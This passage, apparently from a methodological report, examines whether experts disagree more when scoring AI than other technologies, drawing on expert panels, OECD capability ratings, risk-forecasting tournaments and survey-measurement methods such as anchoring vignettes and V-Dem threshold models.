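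No study appears to have measured how closely different language models agree when they score technologies. High agreement would be hard to interpret anyway, because developers train their models on large, heavily overlapping collections of text, so the models are likely to learn the same errors about history. Langfeldt and colleagues note that models retain information better when it is repeated, which favours the standard account of a technology over a specialist's correction. The training texts may also include published ratings and lists, which a model could repeat instead of producing its own scores.

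The shared textbook calculation also applies to models. If the errors of any two models correlate at 0.5, as the coders' errors do in that example, an average of five models is only as accurate as an average of 1.7 independent coders, and an average of even a thousand models is no more accurate than an average of two independent coders. Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. If a single run had a reliability of 0.5, the average of 30 runs would have a reliability of 0.97, but this would show only that the model gives stable answers.

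Hindsight can also affect models' scores. A prompt can tell a model to score the internet as of 1985, but its training texts describe what happened afterwards, and nobody can easily check whether they affected the score. A forecaster who uses models should therefore treat all runs of one model as a single coder and report the models' scores separately from those of human experts. Comparing both sets of scores with a survey or other record, where one exists, would show whether the models add anything beyond the standard account.

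## Whether experts disagree more about AI than about other technologies

Existing studies can't show whether experts disagree more about AI than about other technologies. Expert panels have disagreed widely when scoring AI, but they didn't score other technologies for comparison. Other studies asked the same people about both AI and other risks, but those people were either lay people or forecasters predicting rare catastrophes. These studies can still help in designing a fair comparison.

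### Forecasts of AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer monthly surveys about AI. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, answer the same surveys. In summer 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040 would match each level of the Technological Richter Scale (TRS) from 5 to 10. On average, experts gave a 63 percent probability to level 8, the level of electricity and cars, or higher.

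The panel answered the question again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an average of 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, or 70 percent in total. Among the experts who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

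These probabilities are averages, so they don't show how much experts disagree. The level each expert considered most likely is more informative. In 2026, 53 percent of the experts who answered both times considered level 8 the most likely, up from 38 percent the first time. Even if the other 47 percent all chose the same level, two experts picked at random would agree only about half the time.

The averages limit how large the disagreement can be. Suppose experts divided the remaining 30 percent between level 7 (20 percent) and level 6 (10 percent), which would give a mean of 8.06. The variance of the average forecast would then be about 1.3. That variance includes both each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts, so the standard deviation of the experts' mean levels can be at most about 1.1 levels (the square root of 1.3) and could be much less.

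Individual forecasts also changed more than the small rise in the average suggests. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15 percent raised their expected level by more than one point and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. AI's improvement during those nine months could explain the increases. It is harder to explain the large decreases that way, some of which may have occurred because people read the scale differently the second time.

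### Uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them

Two experts who both say "anything from level 6 to level 10" are uncertain but agree. Two who are sure of different levels disagree. Murphy and colleagues separate uncertainty from disagreement on questions where each expert gave three numbers, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. An expert who answers 10, 20 and 30 percent sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 10 and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 30. The researchers fit a curve to each expert's three numbers, combine the curves, and split the variance of the result:

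total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects a figure of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and another expects 30 with a standard deviation of 15. Their individual variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 225, and disagreement accounts for 44 percent of it.

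Across the panel's first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49 percent. Disagreement's share was 47 percent for forecasts of self-driving taxi trips in 2030 and 59 percent for forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in the same year.

The split does not cover the Richter question, on which experts gave probabilities for six levels instead of percentiles. The same formula would work there, because probabilities across six levels also give a mean and a variance, but a researcher would need each expert's answers.

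Even a split for the Richter question wouldn't show whether experts disagree unusually much about AI, because 51 percent is disagreement's share of the total variance, not its size. Experts' forecasts of next year's bicycle sales might have the same share with a hundredth of the total variance. The share also rises when people become more confident without changing their central forecasts. Disagreement accounted for 63 percent of the variation among the public, but that figure alone can't show whether lay people gave narrower ranges, had central forecasts that were further apart, or both.

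To find out whether experts disagree more about AI than about other technologies, a forecaster needs to compare the variance in their ratings of each. The panel provides no variance for other technologies. Its question gave credit cards as an example of level 7, electricity of level 8 and the wheel of level 9, and asked experts to rate only AI. An expert who considered electricity a 9 could not record that view and may have given AI a higher level instead, so some of the variance in the AI ratings could come from disagreement about electricity.

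Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings of groups and questions, and found a statistically significant difference in only 32, or 7.8 percent. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore within each profession, so recruiting only computer scientists would probably not avoid it.

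Experts can also seem to disagree when they have only read a question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways, even though they had vetted the question extensively beforehand.

### Computer scientists rating AI on human tests

*Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes the 2021 round of a study of AI's abilities by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Eleven computer scientists judged whether AI could answer 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions from a test for adults. They were to imagine a team with a year and up to $1 million to adapt current techniques to the test. Ratings ran from 0 percent for a confident "no" to 100 percent for a confident "yes".

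The experts largely agreed on literacy. At least two thirds of those who gave a definite answer agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. They disagreed so sharply on numeracy that the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate it as well, bringing the group to 15. Five of the 15 had average ratings between 0 and 20 percent, and four between 80 and 100 percent. The group reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 questions.

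OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) measures disagreement among experts by the standard deviation of their average ratings. This was 35.1 points for numeracy in 2021, and between 14.5 and 17.3 in the literacy and science exercises. In terms of variance, the 11 experts disagreed at least four times as much about AI's numeracy as about its literacy, even though they rated both in the same exercise. A study that scored AI on only one attribute could therefore find close agreement or wide disagreement, depending on the attribute.

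The experts were also more confident about numeracy, even though they disagreed about it more. "Maybe" and "don't know" made up 12 percent of numeracy ratings and 20 percent of literacy ratings. Judging disagreement by confidence alone would have wrongly suggested that the experts disagreed more about literacy.

Much of the split over numeracy arose because experts interpreted the instructions differently. Some considered whether AI could be trained to answer each question separately, and tended to give high ratings. Others imagined one system that could handle the whole test, including similar questions it had never seen, and tended to give low ratings. In discussion, experts generally agreed that narrow systems are easier to build than general ones.

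The OECD then rewrote the instructions and raised the hypothetical budget to that of a major commercial project. The four specialists received a description of the test with sample questions, and had to outline a single system that could answer all of it. The standard deviation fell to 24.0, which was still higher than for literacy, though a figure from four people is imprecise. These experts understood the scope of the test in the same way but differed on timing. Those who gave the highest ratings expected a development project to succeed in under a year. The expert who gave the lowest was rating existing systems, but agreed that AI would probably pass within a year.

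Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the OECD's methods, report that kappa was generally low across the exercises. Several rounds of better instructions did not produce adequate agreement on the numerical ratings, although experts broadly agreed in most cases once their discussions and written reasons were taken into account. The OECD therefore shifted its focus from expert ratings to direct tests of AI systems. In June 2025 it published indicators that place AI on five-level scales in nine areas, such as language and creativity. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the scales draw on technical benchmarks, and a group of 30 experts helped link the results to human abilities. Experts still judge which level each result corresponds to, but they now start from the same measurements.

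Experts' average rating can be useful even when they disagree. Researchers compared experts' average ratings for 16 science questions from the OECD's test for 15-year-olds with the answers of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. For 13 of the questions, the average was above 50 percent if GPT-3.5 answered correctly and below 50 percent if it failed. The other three averages were close to 50 percent. GPT-3.5 correctly answered one question rated at 47 percent and failed two rated at 55 and 62 percent.

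The OECD's experts scored only AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* also covers only AI, with 119 academic AI experts rating 71 of its possible uses and effects. Its data could show which aspects of AI divide experts most, but not whether experts would disagree as much about nuclear power or gene editing.

### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI and other causes

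In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same 169 forecasters, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, estimated the chance of disaster from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. They then exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreements, the largest about AI, that hardly narrowed during the tournament.

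The apparent size of a disagreement depends on the scale used to measure it. A raw scale measures differences in percentage points, while a logarithmic scale measures ratios, so the step from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as the step from 1 to 10 percent. The table shows, on both scales, the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as one in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

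| AI catastrophe by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 points | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 points | 6.8 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 points | 5.6 |

The two groups disagree 29 times as much about 2100 as about 2030 on the raw scale, but only about half as much on the logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can also change which of two risks forecasters disagree about more. Suppose two forecasters put the risk from AI at 2 and 12 percent, and the risk from an asteroid impact at 0.01 and 0.2 percent. They disagree more about AI in percentage points, but more about asteroids in ratio terms, since their estimates differ by a factor of 20 for asteroids and 6 for AI.

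Both the percentage-point scale and the logarithmic scale also give great weight to a few people's answers. The superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but the standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points and the highest answer was 21.9 percent. In a group of about 80, that answer alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.4 points even if everyone else had answered zero. On a logarithmic scale, the smallest answers have the most influence. Changing an estimate from one in a million to one in a trillion counts as much as changing it from one in a million to certainty. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, which has no logarithm, so an analyst has to drop those answers or replace them with an arbitrary small number.

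The range of the middle half of the answers is a better basis for comparing risks, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. The organisers have released the individual forecasts, so a researcher could take the people who judged every risk and report this range for AI, nuclear war and pathogens, both in percentage points and as a ratio. If AI had the widest range on both scales, the finding would not depend on which scale was used. It would still apply only to estimates of the probability of an extremely rare event. People who agree on how widely a technology is used may disagree greatly about whether it will kill a tenth of humanity.

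More recent data come from a May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale, both from AI and from any cause. If AI progressed rapidly by 2030, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 percent for AI and 15 percent for all causes. If progress was slow, the median for AI was 2 percent.

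These medians don't show how much experts disagreed about each risk, and "any cause" includes AI. An analyst with the individual answers could subtract each person's figure for AI from their total, then compare the spread of the remainders with the spread of the AI figures. But each remainder would combine war, disease and natural disasters, and disagreements about the separate risks could partly cancel out.

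### The Basel Risk Norms

The Basel Risk Norms cover many more technologies. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected lay people's ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. In one group, 1,506 people rated the sources' riskiness from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 people rated the sources from 1 to 7 on nearly the same nine characteristics used in the 1978 study of 30 activities and technologies.

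No participant rated every source. People in the first group each rated 100 sources and those in the second each rated 20, which comes to about 150 risk ratings per source and 47 ratings per characteristic. Of the 150 or so people who rated AI's riskiness, only about 15 would also have rated nuclear energy. Comparing AI with other sources is still fair because a computer assigned the sources more or less at random, so people who favour extreme ratings should be about as common among those who rated AI as among those who rated any other source.

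With 150 ratings, a researcher could estimate the standard deviation for AI to within about 11 percent, assuming the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The researcher could then rank AI among dozens of other technologies on the list, instead of the five in the invented table, but would have to leave out murder and war because they aren't technologies.

Hussain and colleagues do not compare disagreement about AI with disagreement about other technologies. They aimed to predict the average rating of each risk source from patterns in language, and the reliabilities they report, 0.995 for riskiness and 0.95 for the nine characteristics, are also for averages. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of one person's ratings would be only about 0.57 for riskiness and 0.29 for a characteristic. Raters could therefore disagree a great deal about individual sources, including AI, even though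 the averages are highly reliable.

Even a clear result from these data would be of limited use to a forecaster. The participants were lay people who rated only risk, not attributes such as breadth of use. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting the ratings on October 10, 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT was released, when most participants had probably never knowingly used a language model. If their ratings of AI varied widely, unfamiliarity could be the reason.

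### Present attributes and forecasts

Most expert scores for AI are forecasts, whereas scores for electricity or the printing press describe things that have already happened. A study that compares the two may find more disagreement about AI simply because people disagree more about the future.

Murphy and colleagues' figures show how large this effect can be. Experts forecast the share of American work hours in which people would use generative AI. For 2025, the year of the survey, the combined forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and disagreement between experts accounted for 35 percent of the variance. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points and disagreement accounted for 47 percent. Disagreement alone therefore contributed a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for 2025 and 15 points for 2030. The same experts, forecasting the same attribute of the same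 technology, disagreed more than four times as much about 2030 as about 2025.

Part of the increase in disagreement arises because the numbers are larger. The survey gave experts a recent share of about 2 percent, so they had little room to disagree below that figure, while their forecasts for 2030 could be much higher. A forecaster who calculates distances between technologies from raw scores would still face the larger disagreement.

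Disagreement about a forecast can also disappear when the event happens. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave 60 percent, but a quarter gave less than 30 percent and another quarter more than 81 percent. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

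Nearly everyone on the panel would have agreed in 2025 that AI had not yet solved such a problem, and nearly everyone would now agree that it has. Their forecasts in between ranged from unlikely to very likely. A researcher who used those forecasts to score AI's mathematical ability would have found the panel deeply divided, and might have concluded that AI is unusually hard to score. But the experts disagreed about how soon AI would solve such a problem, and that disagreement lasted little more than a year.

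Experts sometimes disagree even when they score present capabilities. The OECD asked its experts about current techniques, and they still split over numeracy. But the question allowed for a year of further development, which made it partly a forecast, and the four specialists disagreed largely about what that year would bring. They would have had less to disagree about if the question had asked what a specific system could do on a specific date.

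Experts already know how past technologies turned out, so a fair comparison of forecasts needs other technologies whose outcomes are still unknown, such as gene editing, quantum computers and fusion power. AI's newness is enough to explain the disagreement about it if experts disagree as much about these technologies, but not if they disagree much more about AI.

### A study that would answer the question

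The most direct test is a crossed design, in which every expert scores AI and every other technology by the same written rules. It would need to include both established and young technologies, with separate scores for different dates.

| Technologies | Scored as of | What the scores would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 19 other young technologies and 20 established ones | Today | Whether experts disagree more about AI as it is now |
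| AI and the 19 other young technologies | 2040 | Whether they disagree more about AI's future |
| The 20 established technologies | The age AI is now | How much they disagree about a technology's early years, with some help from hindsight |

The rank test can just reach the 5 percent level with 19 other young technologies, and 2.5 percent with the full list of 40. Eleven of the 19 could come from the World Economic Forum's survey of twelve emerging technologies. The researchers should choose the other eight by a published rule before scoring begins, and include some that are known to divide people, as nuclear power does in the established group.

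The study would have about 30 experts from several professions score AI and past technologies on three attributes with countable anchors, such as the number of industries that use the technology. "AI" would need as specific a definition as the other entries, for example language models and the products built on them. Experts would work alone, see the technologies in random order, and not know that the study was about AI. Experts who knew might score AI more carefully than the other technologies, or use its scores to make a point.

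Experts would also give a range for each score, so that researchers could separate uncertainty from disagreement for every technology. A month later, the experts would score a few technologies again. AI would change little in a month, so researchers could use the repeated scores to see how much of the difference between two experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency. The nine-month gap in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was too long for this.

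Researchers would first subtract each expert's average score from that expert's scores, so that people who score everything high don't add to the apparent disagreement. They would then calculate the variance of the scores for each technology, average it over the three attributes, and rank the technologies to see where AI falls. A second analysis would compare AI only with technologies that have similar average scores, because scores near the ends of the scale have less room to vary.

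The design calls for 240 scores per expert, which would take about four hours at a minute per score. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel receive $2,000 a year for 12 surveys that take a median of 44 minutes each, or about $227 an hour. At that rate, 30 experts would cost about $27,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than the budget. When the OECD sought computer scientists for its science exercise, it contacted 189 people and received 33 completed surveys, 15 of them from graduate students. More than half of the experienced researchers offered only an €800 fee completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report.

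## What disagreement about AI's scores consists of

If a study did find that experts disagree more about AI than about other technologies, researchers would still need to explain why. Two coders can give AI different scores because they have different systems in mind, score AI as of different dates, or use the scale differently. They may also have read different evidence, or interpreted the same evidence using different theories of how technologies spread. The table shows how each cause could have produced AI's scores for breadth of use in the six-technology example.

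| Cause | How it could produce 7, 4, 6 and 3 | Observation that would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different systems | Coder 1 scores all machine learning, Coder 2 chatbots, Coder 3 all generative AI, Coder 4 agents that work unaided | Coders name different systems when asked what they scored | A definition that names the systems |
| Different dates | Coder 1 scores 2040, Coder 2 today, Coder 3 2030, Coder 4 2023 | Scores converge when everyone scores the same year | A fixed scoring date |
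| Different scale use | All four believe that 12 of 20 industries use AI, but describe this as anything from "used in some areas" to "used almost everywhere" | Coders who score AI higher also score other cases of the same known breadth higher | Countable anchors, or a correction based on shared cases |
| Different evidence | The coders rely on four surveys, which report 18, 9, 14 and 5 industries | Scores converge once everyone has read all four surveys | A shared dossier |
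| Different theories | All four forecast 2040 from the same surveys, but Coders 1 and 3 expect firms to adopt AI much faster than Coders 2 and 4 do | Scores stay apart after everyone reads the same evidence, but converge when everyone assumes the same speed of adoption | Separate scores for each assumption |

Several causes can operate at once, and coders also make plain mistakes.

### Different systems and different dates

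Researchers can check for these two causes by asking each coder which systems and which year they had in mind. A clearer definition can reduce disagreement considerably. In the OECD's numeracy exercise, the variance of experts' average ratings was about half as large under the revised instructions, though only four people, all new to the exercise, answered that version. The date can matter even more. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts' forecasts of generative AI use at work differed more than four times as much for 2030 as for 2025.

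The two causes often occur together, because a coder who scores AI as it might be in 2040 is probably also imagining systems that nobody has built yet. To separate the causes, researchers could have every coder score the same named products for two years, and then score two kinds of AI for the same year.

### Differences in scale use

Coders who hold the same view of a technology may still give it different scores. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, illustrate this with age. If a survey asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children, a 45-year-old might answer "elderly" in a country where few people live long and "middle-aged" in one where most do. Both respondents know they are 45, but they have different thresholds, the points at which one answer changes to the next.

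Coders' thresholds can differ in several ways. One coder may score everything a point higher than another, which researchers can correct by subtracting each coder's average. Another coder may avoid the ends of the scale, so that all technologies look alike. Subtracting an average doesn't correct for that, or for a coder who readily gives a 6 but almost never a 7.

King and colleagues propose measuring differences in how respondents use a rating scale with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Every respondent rates these cases on the same scale as the real question. Because everyone rates the same cases, differences in their ratings reflect differences in scale use, apart from random error.

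They tried the method in 2002 with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, who rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated how much say five fictional people had in getting clean drinking water, which they all lacked. These ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate had promised to help and was about to win an election, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. In the raw answers, Mexican respondents reported less say than Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party from office. Correcting for how respondents rated the fictional people reversed the order. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

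A forecaster could write vignettes about breadth of use. Suppose two new coders, Ana and Ben, use the vague rubric to score AI and three invented products.

| Case | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor that 4 of 20 industries use | 2 | 3 |
| A coating that 9 of 20 industries use | 3 | 5 |
| An adhesive that 16 of 20 industries use | 5 | 7 |
| AI | 4 | 6 |

Ana's and Ben's scores for AI differ by two points, but both place AI between the coating and the adhesive. King and colleagues' simplest correction replaces each score with its position among the coder's vignette scores. With three vignettes there are seven positions, from 1 (below the lowest vignette) to 7 (above the highest), with even numbers for ties. Ana and Ben both get a 5, so the whole gap comes from how they use the scale. If Ana had instead given the three products 3, 5 and 7, as Ben did, AI would be in position 3 for her and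 position 5 for him, and they would really disagree about AI.

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that coders apply the same standards to the vignettes as to AI. A coder tired of hype might violate it by holding AI to a higher standard than an unknown adhesive when judging whether each is widespread. Vignette equivalence means that all coders understand each description in the same way. It would fail if one coder's count of users included firms that merely buy goods made with the adhesive. Vignettes also cannot correct for coders who attach different meanings to "AI", because the method adjusts only for how coders use the answer categories.

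### Past technologies as anchors

In a crossed design, the past technologies can serve as rough vignettes. Political scientists have used real cases this way since 1977, when Aldrich and McKelvey used voters' ratings of the same candidates to compare the voters' own political positions. King and colleagues point out that such anchors are weaker when candidates try to look different to different voters. Coders may likewise have different beliefs about how widely printing presses were used, whereas the description of an invented adhesive specifies its breadth.

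Even so, the scores for past technologies nearly rule out scale use as the explanation for the widest gap in the six-technology example. Coder 1 gave AI a 7 and Coder 4 gave it a 3, but they gave identical scores to four of the five past technologies, and Coder 4 scored the fifth, the printing press, one point higher than Coder 1 did. Different thresholds can change the scores or turn a small difference into a tie, but they can't reverse the order of two technologies, and Coder 1 placed AI above cryptography while Coder 4 placed it below.

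Subtracting each coder's average score for the past technologies from their AI score confirms this. The variance of the AI scores rises from 3.33 to 3.76 because the coder who scored the past technologies highest gave AI the lowest score.

### A model of each coder's thresholds

Researchers can also estimate thresholds statistically. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has about five experts rate each country in each year on questions such as whether citizens are free from political killings. The answers run from 0 to 4, where 2 means "somewhat respected" and 3 means "mostly respected". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) warn in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly", so even five identical scores don't prove that the experts fully agree.

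Like the ordered-probit model, V-Dem's model uses thresholds to convert positions on a continuous scale into scores, but it gives each expert separate thresholds. Each expert perceives a case's true position with some error, and the typical size of that error, σ, measures the expert's reliability. The formula is:

probability of a score = F((upper threshold − true position) / σ) − F((lower threshold − true position) / σ)

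F gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a technology's true position is 5, and a coder with a σ of 0.5 gives a 5 whenever they perceive the position as between 4.5 and 5.5. The probability of a 5 is then 68 percent. A second coder with the same σ, but with every threshold one point lower, gives a 6 with the same probability. A third has the first coder's thresholds but a σ of 1.5, and gives a 5 only 26 percent of the time. With enough scores from each coder, the model can treat the second coder's 6 like the first coder's 5 and give the third coder's scores less weight.

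Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, used simulations to compare models of this type with the usual averaging of experts' scores. The models did better when the simulated experts differed realistically in thresholds and reliability, and they generally still did well when the experts didn't differ at all. Pemstein and colleagues cite a later test in which the V-Dem model did about as well as other proposed methods, or better, under a variety of assumptions. Marquardt and Pemstein helped develop the V-Dem model, and simulations test a method only under conditions that researchers choose. Still, the result for experts who don't differ suggests that correcting for differences does little harm when there are none.

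The gain would probably be smaller in a comparison of technologies. Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, so a strict group of experts can make their country look worse than its neighbours. In a crossed design, every coder scores every technology, so each technology gets the same mix of strict and generous coders. If all the coders rank the technologies in the same order, their average scores will preserve that order, though the gaps between the scores may still be distorted.

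The model also needs a lot of data. On a seven-level scale, each coder has six thresholds and a σ. For the six-technology example, the model would have to estimate 28 of these values and six true positions from 24 scores, so the results would depend mostly on prior assumptions. If 30 experts scored 40 technologies, there would be 1,200 scores for 250 unknowns.

A more basic problem for AI is that the model assumes each case has a single true position. If Coder 1 scored all machine learning and Coder 4 scored only unaided agents, no single position describes both. The model would probably place AI somewhere in between and treat the difference as error, so the forecaster has to settle what counts as AI before using the model.

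### Mistakes by trained coders

Coders can also disagree when they all read the same text. The Comparative Manifesto Project estimates where political parties stand by sorting each statement in their election programmes into policy categories. Nearly every programme has been coded only once, by a single coder. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to recode sample texts and compared the results with the project's official coding. They concluded that misclassification was "serious and systemic" and recommended a much simpler coding scheme.

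Benoit's (2011) lecture slides, *Day 3*, reproduce part of a New Zealand programme that shows how such errors can arise. The official coding puts a statement supporting full employment under "economic goals". Two statements later, it puts a refusal to accept unemployment as a tool of economic management under support for labour groups. A competent coder could easily put both in the same category.

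Together, such choices can greatly change a text's overall score. The project's left-right index subtracts the percentage of left-wing statements from the percentage of right-wing ones. For one test text, the official coding gave 25.2, well to the right, while the median test coder's result was 5.96, close to the centre. The project had already divided this text into statements, so the coders were all coding the same ones. When coders had to divide a text themselves, the number of statements they found had a standard deviation of 19.

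Agreement among untrained coders also varies greatly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people without training or pilot rounds labelled texts from a range of published studies. Krippendorff's alpha fell below the usual thresholds for some studies, partly because one answer was much more common than the other. The paper found no systematic evidence that the three disagreed more with the original annotators or subject specialists than with one another.

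Some of the disagreement about AI's scores may therefore be ordinary error. The spread in the same coders' scores for past technologies gives a rough idea of how much error to expect, although AI could be harder to score.

### Borderline cases

People disagree most about things that only partly fit a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to judge 540 item-category pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends. They answered "yes" 52 percent of the time when asked whether a parachute is a vehicle, and 30 percent of them changed their answer between sessions.

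If economists split evenly on whether AI is a general-purpose technology, AI may be a borderline case, like the parachute. If AI were as clearly outside that category as a cucumber is outside furniture, economists should largely agree that it doesn't belong.

Unfamiliarity could also explain a split. Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that people were generally more likely to accept an item the more typical it was of the category. Some items departed from this pattern, partly because people were unfamiliar with them. Experts who know little about recent AI systems could likewise be divided about a case that better-informed experts would find clear.

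Being near a boundary between two levels also can't easily explain a wide gap on a seven-level scale. If AI is used in 13 or 14 industries, one coder might reasonably give it a 5 and another a 6. But if one gives it a 3 and another a 7, they probably applied different criteria as well as different cutoffs.

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, distinguish different cutoffs from different criteria by checking whether groups of people rank items in the same order. If everyone thinks a sport must be physically demanding but some people require more exertion than others, hiking will get more votes than darts in every group. If some people care more about rules and competition, darts will get more votes among them. Verheyen and Storms looked for groups with different orders among 250 students who judged eight categories. They found that the students differed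 only in their cutoffs for fruits, vegetables and furniture, but also differed in their criteria for the other five categories, which included sports, tools and sciences.

In the six-technology example, Coders 1 and 4 rank the past technologies in the same order and differ only on where AI belongs. They therefore seem to share a concept of breadth but to have different systems, dates, evidence or theories in mind when they score AI.

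A single coder's criteria can also change. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré had 60 students judge six categories twice, about a month apart. Their analysis indicated that 73 percent of the students had switched criteria for at least one category. An expert scoring AI might similarly think of chatbots one month and all machine learning the next, so a gap between two coders' scores may not reflect a lasting difference of opinion.

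### What remains after the instructions improve

Suppose a forecaster improves the coding scheme one step at a time, with these invented results for AI.

| Instructions | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 | Coder 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Same systems | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Same systems and date | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Countable anchors added | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.92 |
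| Shared dossier added | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |

When the coders score the same systems on the same date and scale, just over a quarter of the original variance in AI's scores remains. This is about twice the average variance for the past technologies, down from nearly eight times. The forecaster would have to rescore the past technologies under the new instructions, because their variances might fall too.

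A vague name or an unspecified scoring date can cause coders to disagree about any technology, including nuclear fission and electricity. Differences in how coders use the scale would also affect their scores for any technology. Only the disagreement that remains after accounting for these causes could bear on how unusual AI is. If experts agree on what they are scoring and still reach different answers, the evidence about AI may be thin or fit several theories. The cause may also be ordinary error, or simply that AI is young.

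The name "AI" may be loose because no earlier technology changed so quickly or covered such different products. If so, a forecaster can score speed of change and variety of products as separate attributes, for AI and for the past technologies, rather than infer them from confusion over what "AI" means in a question about breadth, which is a poor measure of either.

Researchers can separate evidence from theory by giving every coder the same dossier and then asking for conditional scores. Suppose Coders 1 and 4 both expect a 7 in 2040 if firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted the web, and both expect a 3 if adoption takes as long as electrification did. They would then agree about what each scenario implies and disagree only about which is more likely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel similarly collected separate estimates about catastrophe under rapid and slow progress.

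The invented results also simplify the method. Coders who score AI five times will remember their earlier answers, and their scores may converge for that reason alone. A real study would do better to assign new coders at random to different versions of the instructions. How much variance each improvement removes may also depend on the order in which researchers introduce the improvements.

### The case for keeping disagreement

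Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault. The blog post *Paying Attention to Marginalised Groups in Human and Computational Content Coding* (Snurb, 2024) summarises a talk by Ahrabhi Kathirgamalingam about coding racism in German news reports. Coders' own experiences of racism affected how they coded the texts. Reliability tests tend to be based on the assumption that there is one correct answer, and Kathirgamalingam argued that there may not always be one. Forcing these coders to agree would have hidden a real difference in how people read the reports.

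Verheyen and colleagues describe a similar idea, faultless disagreement, in which two people apply a vague word differently and neither is wrong. For example, two experts might both be right about how "controllable" AI is if one thinks of shutting down a data centre and the other of recalling a model that millions of people have downloaded. The idea doesn't apply to factual questions, such as how many industries passed a stated threshold last year.

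Researchers commonly improve a coding scheme until agreement passes some threshold, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) criticise this practice in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* and show that it can severely bias the estimates.

A forecaster can define the technology precisely and still preserve disagreement among coders. If some coders score chatbots and others score all machine learning, the forecaster learns more by listing these as two technologies and asking everyone to score both. When coders disagree because they hold different theories, the forecaster can publish each coder's scores and assumptions, so readers can see which assumption leads to a 3 and which to a 7.

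## Whether low reliability shows that AI lies outside the historical range

Experts may still disagree more about AI than about past technologies after a forecaster has named the systems, fixed the date and given every coder the same evidence. This is only weak evidence that AI has no real precedent and that base rates from history don't apply to it, because coders who disagree widely about AI may each find a close precedent for it. Coders may also agree completely on scores that place AI far from every past technology.

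### Three meanings of "outside"

Each scored technology is a point in a feature space, which has one axis for each attribute. The historical range is the part of that space that past technologies occupy. AI could lie outside this range in three ways.

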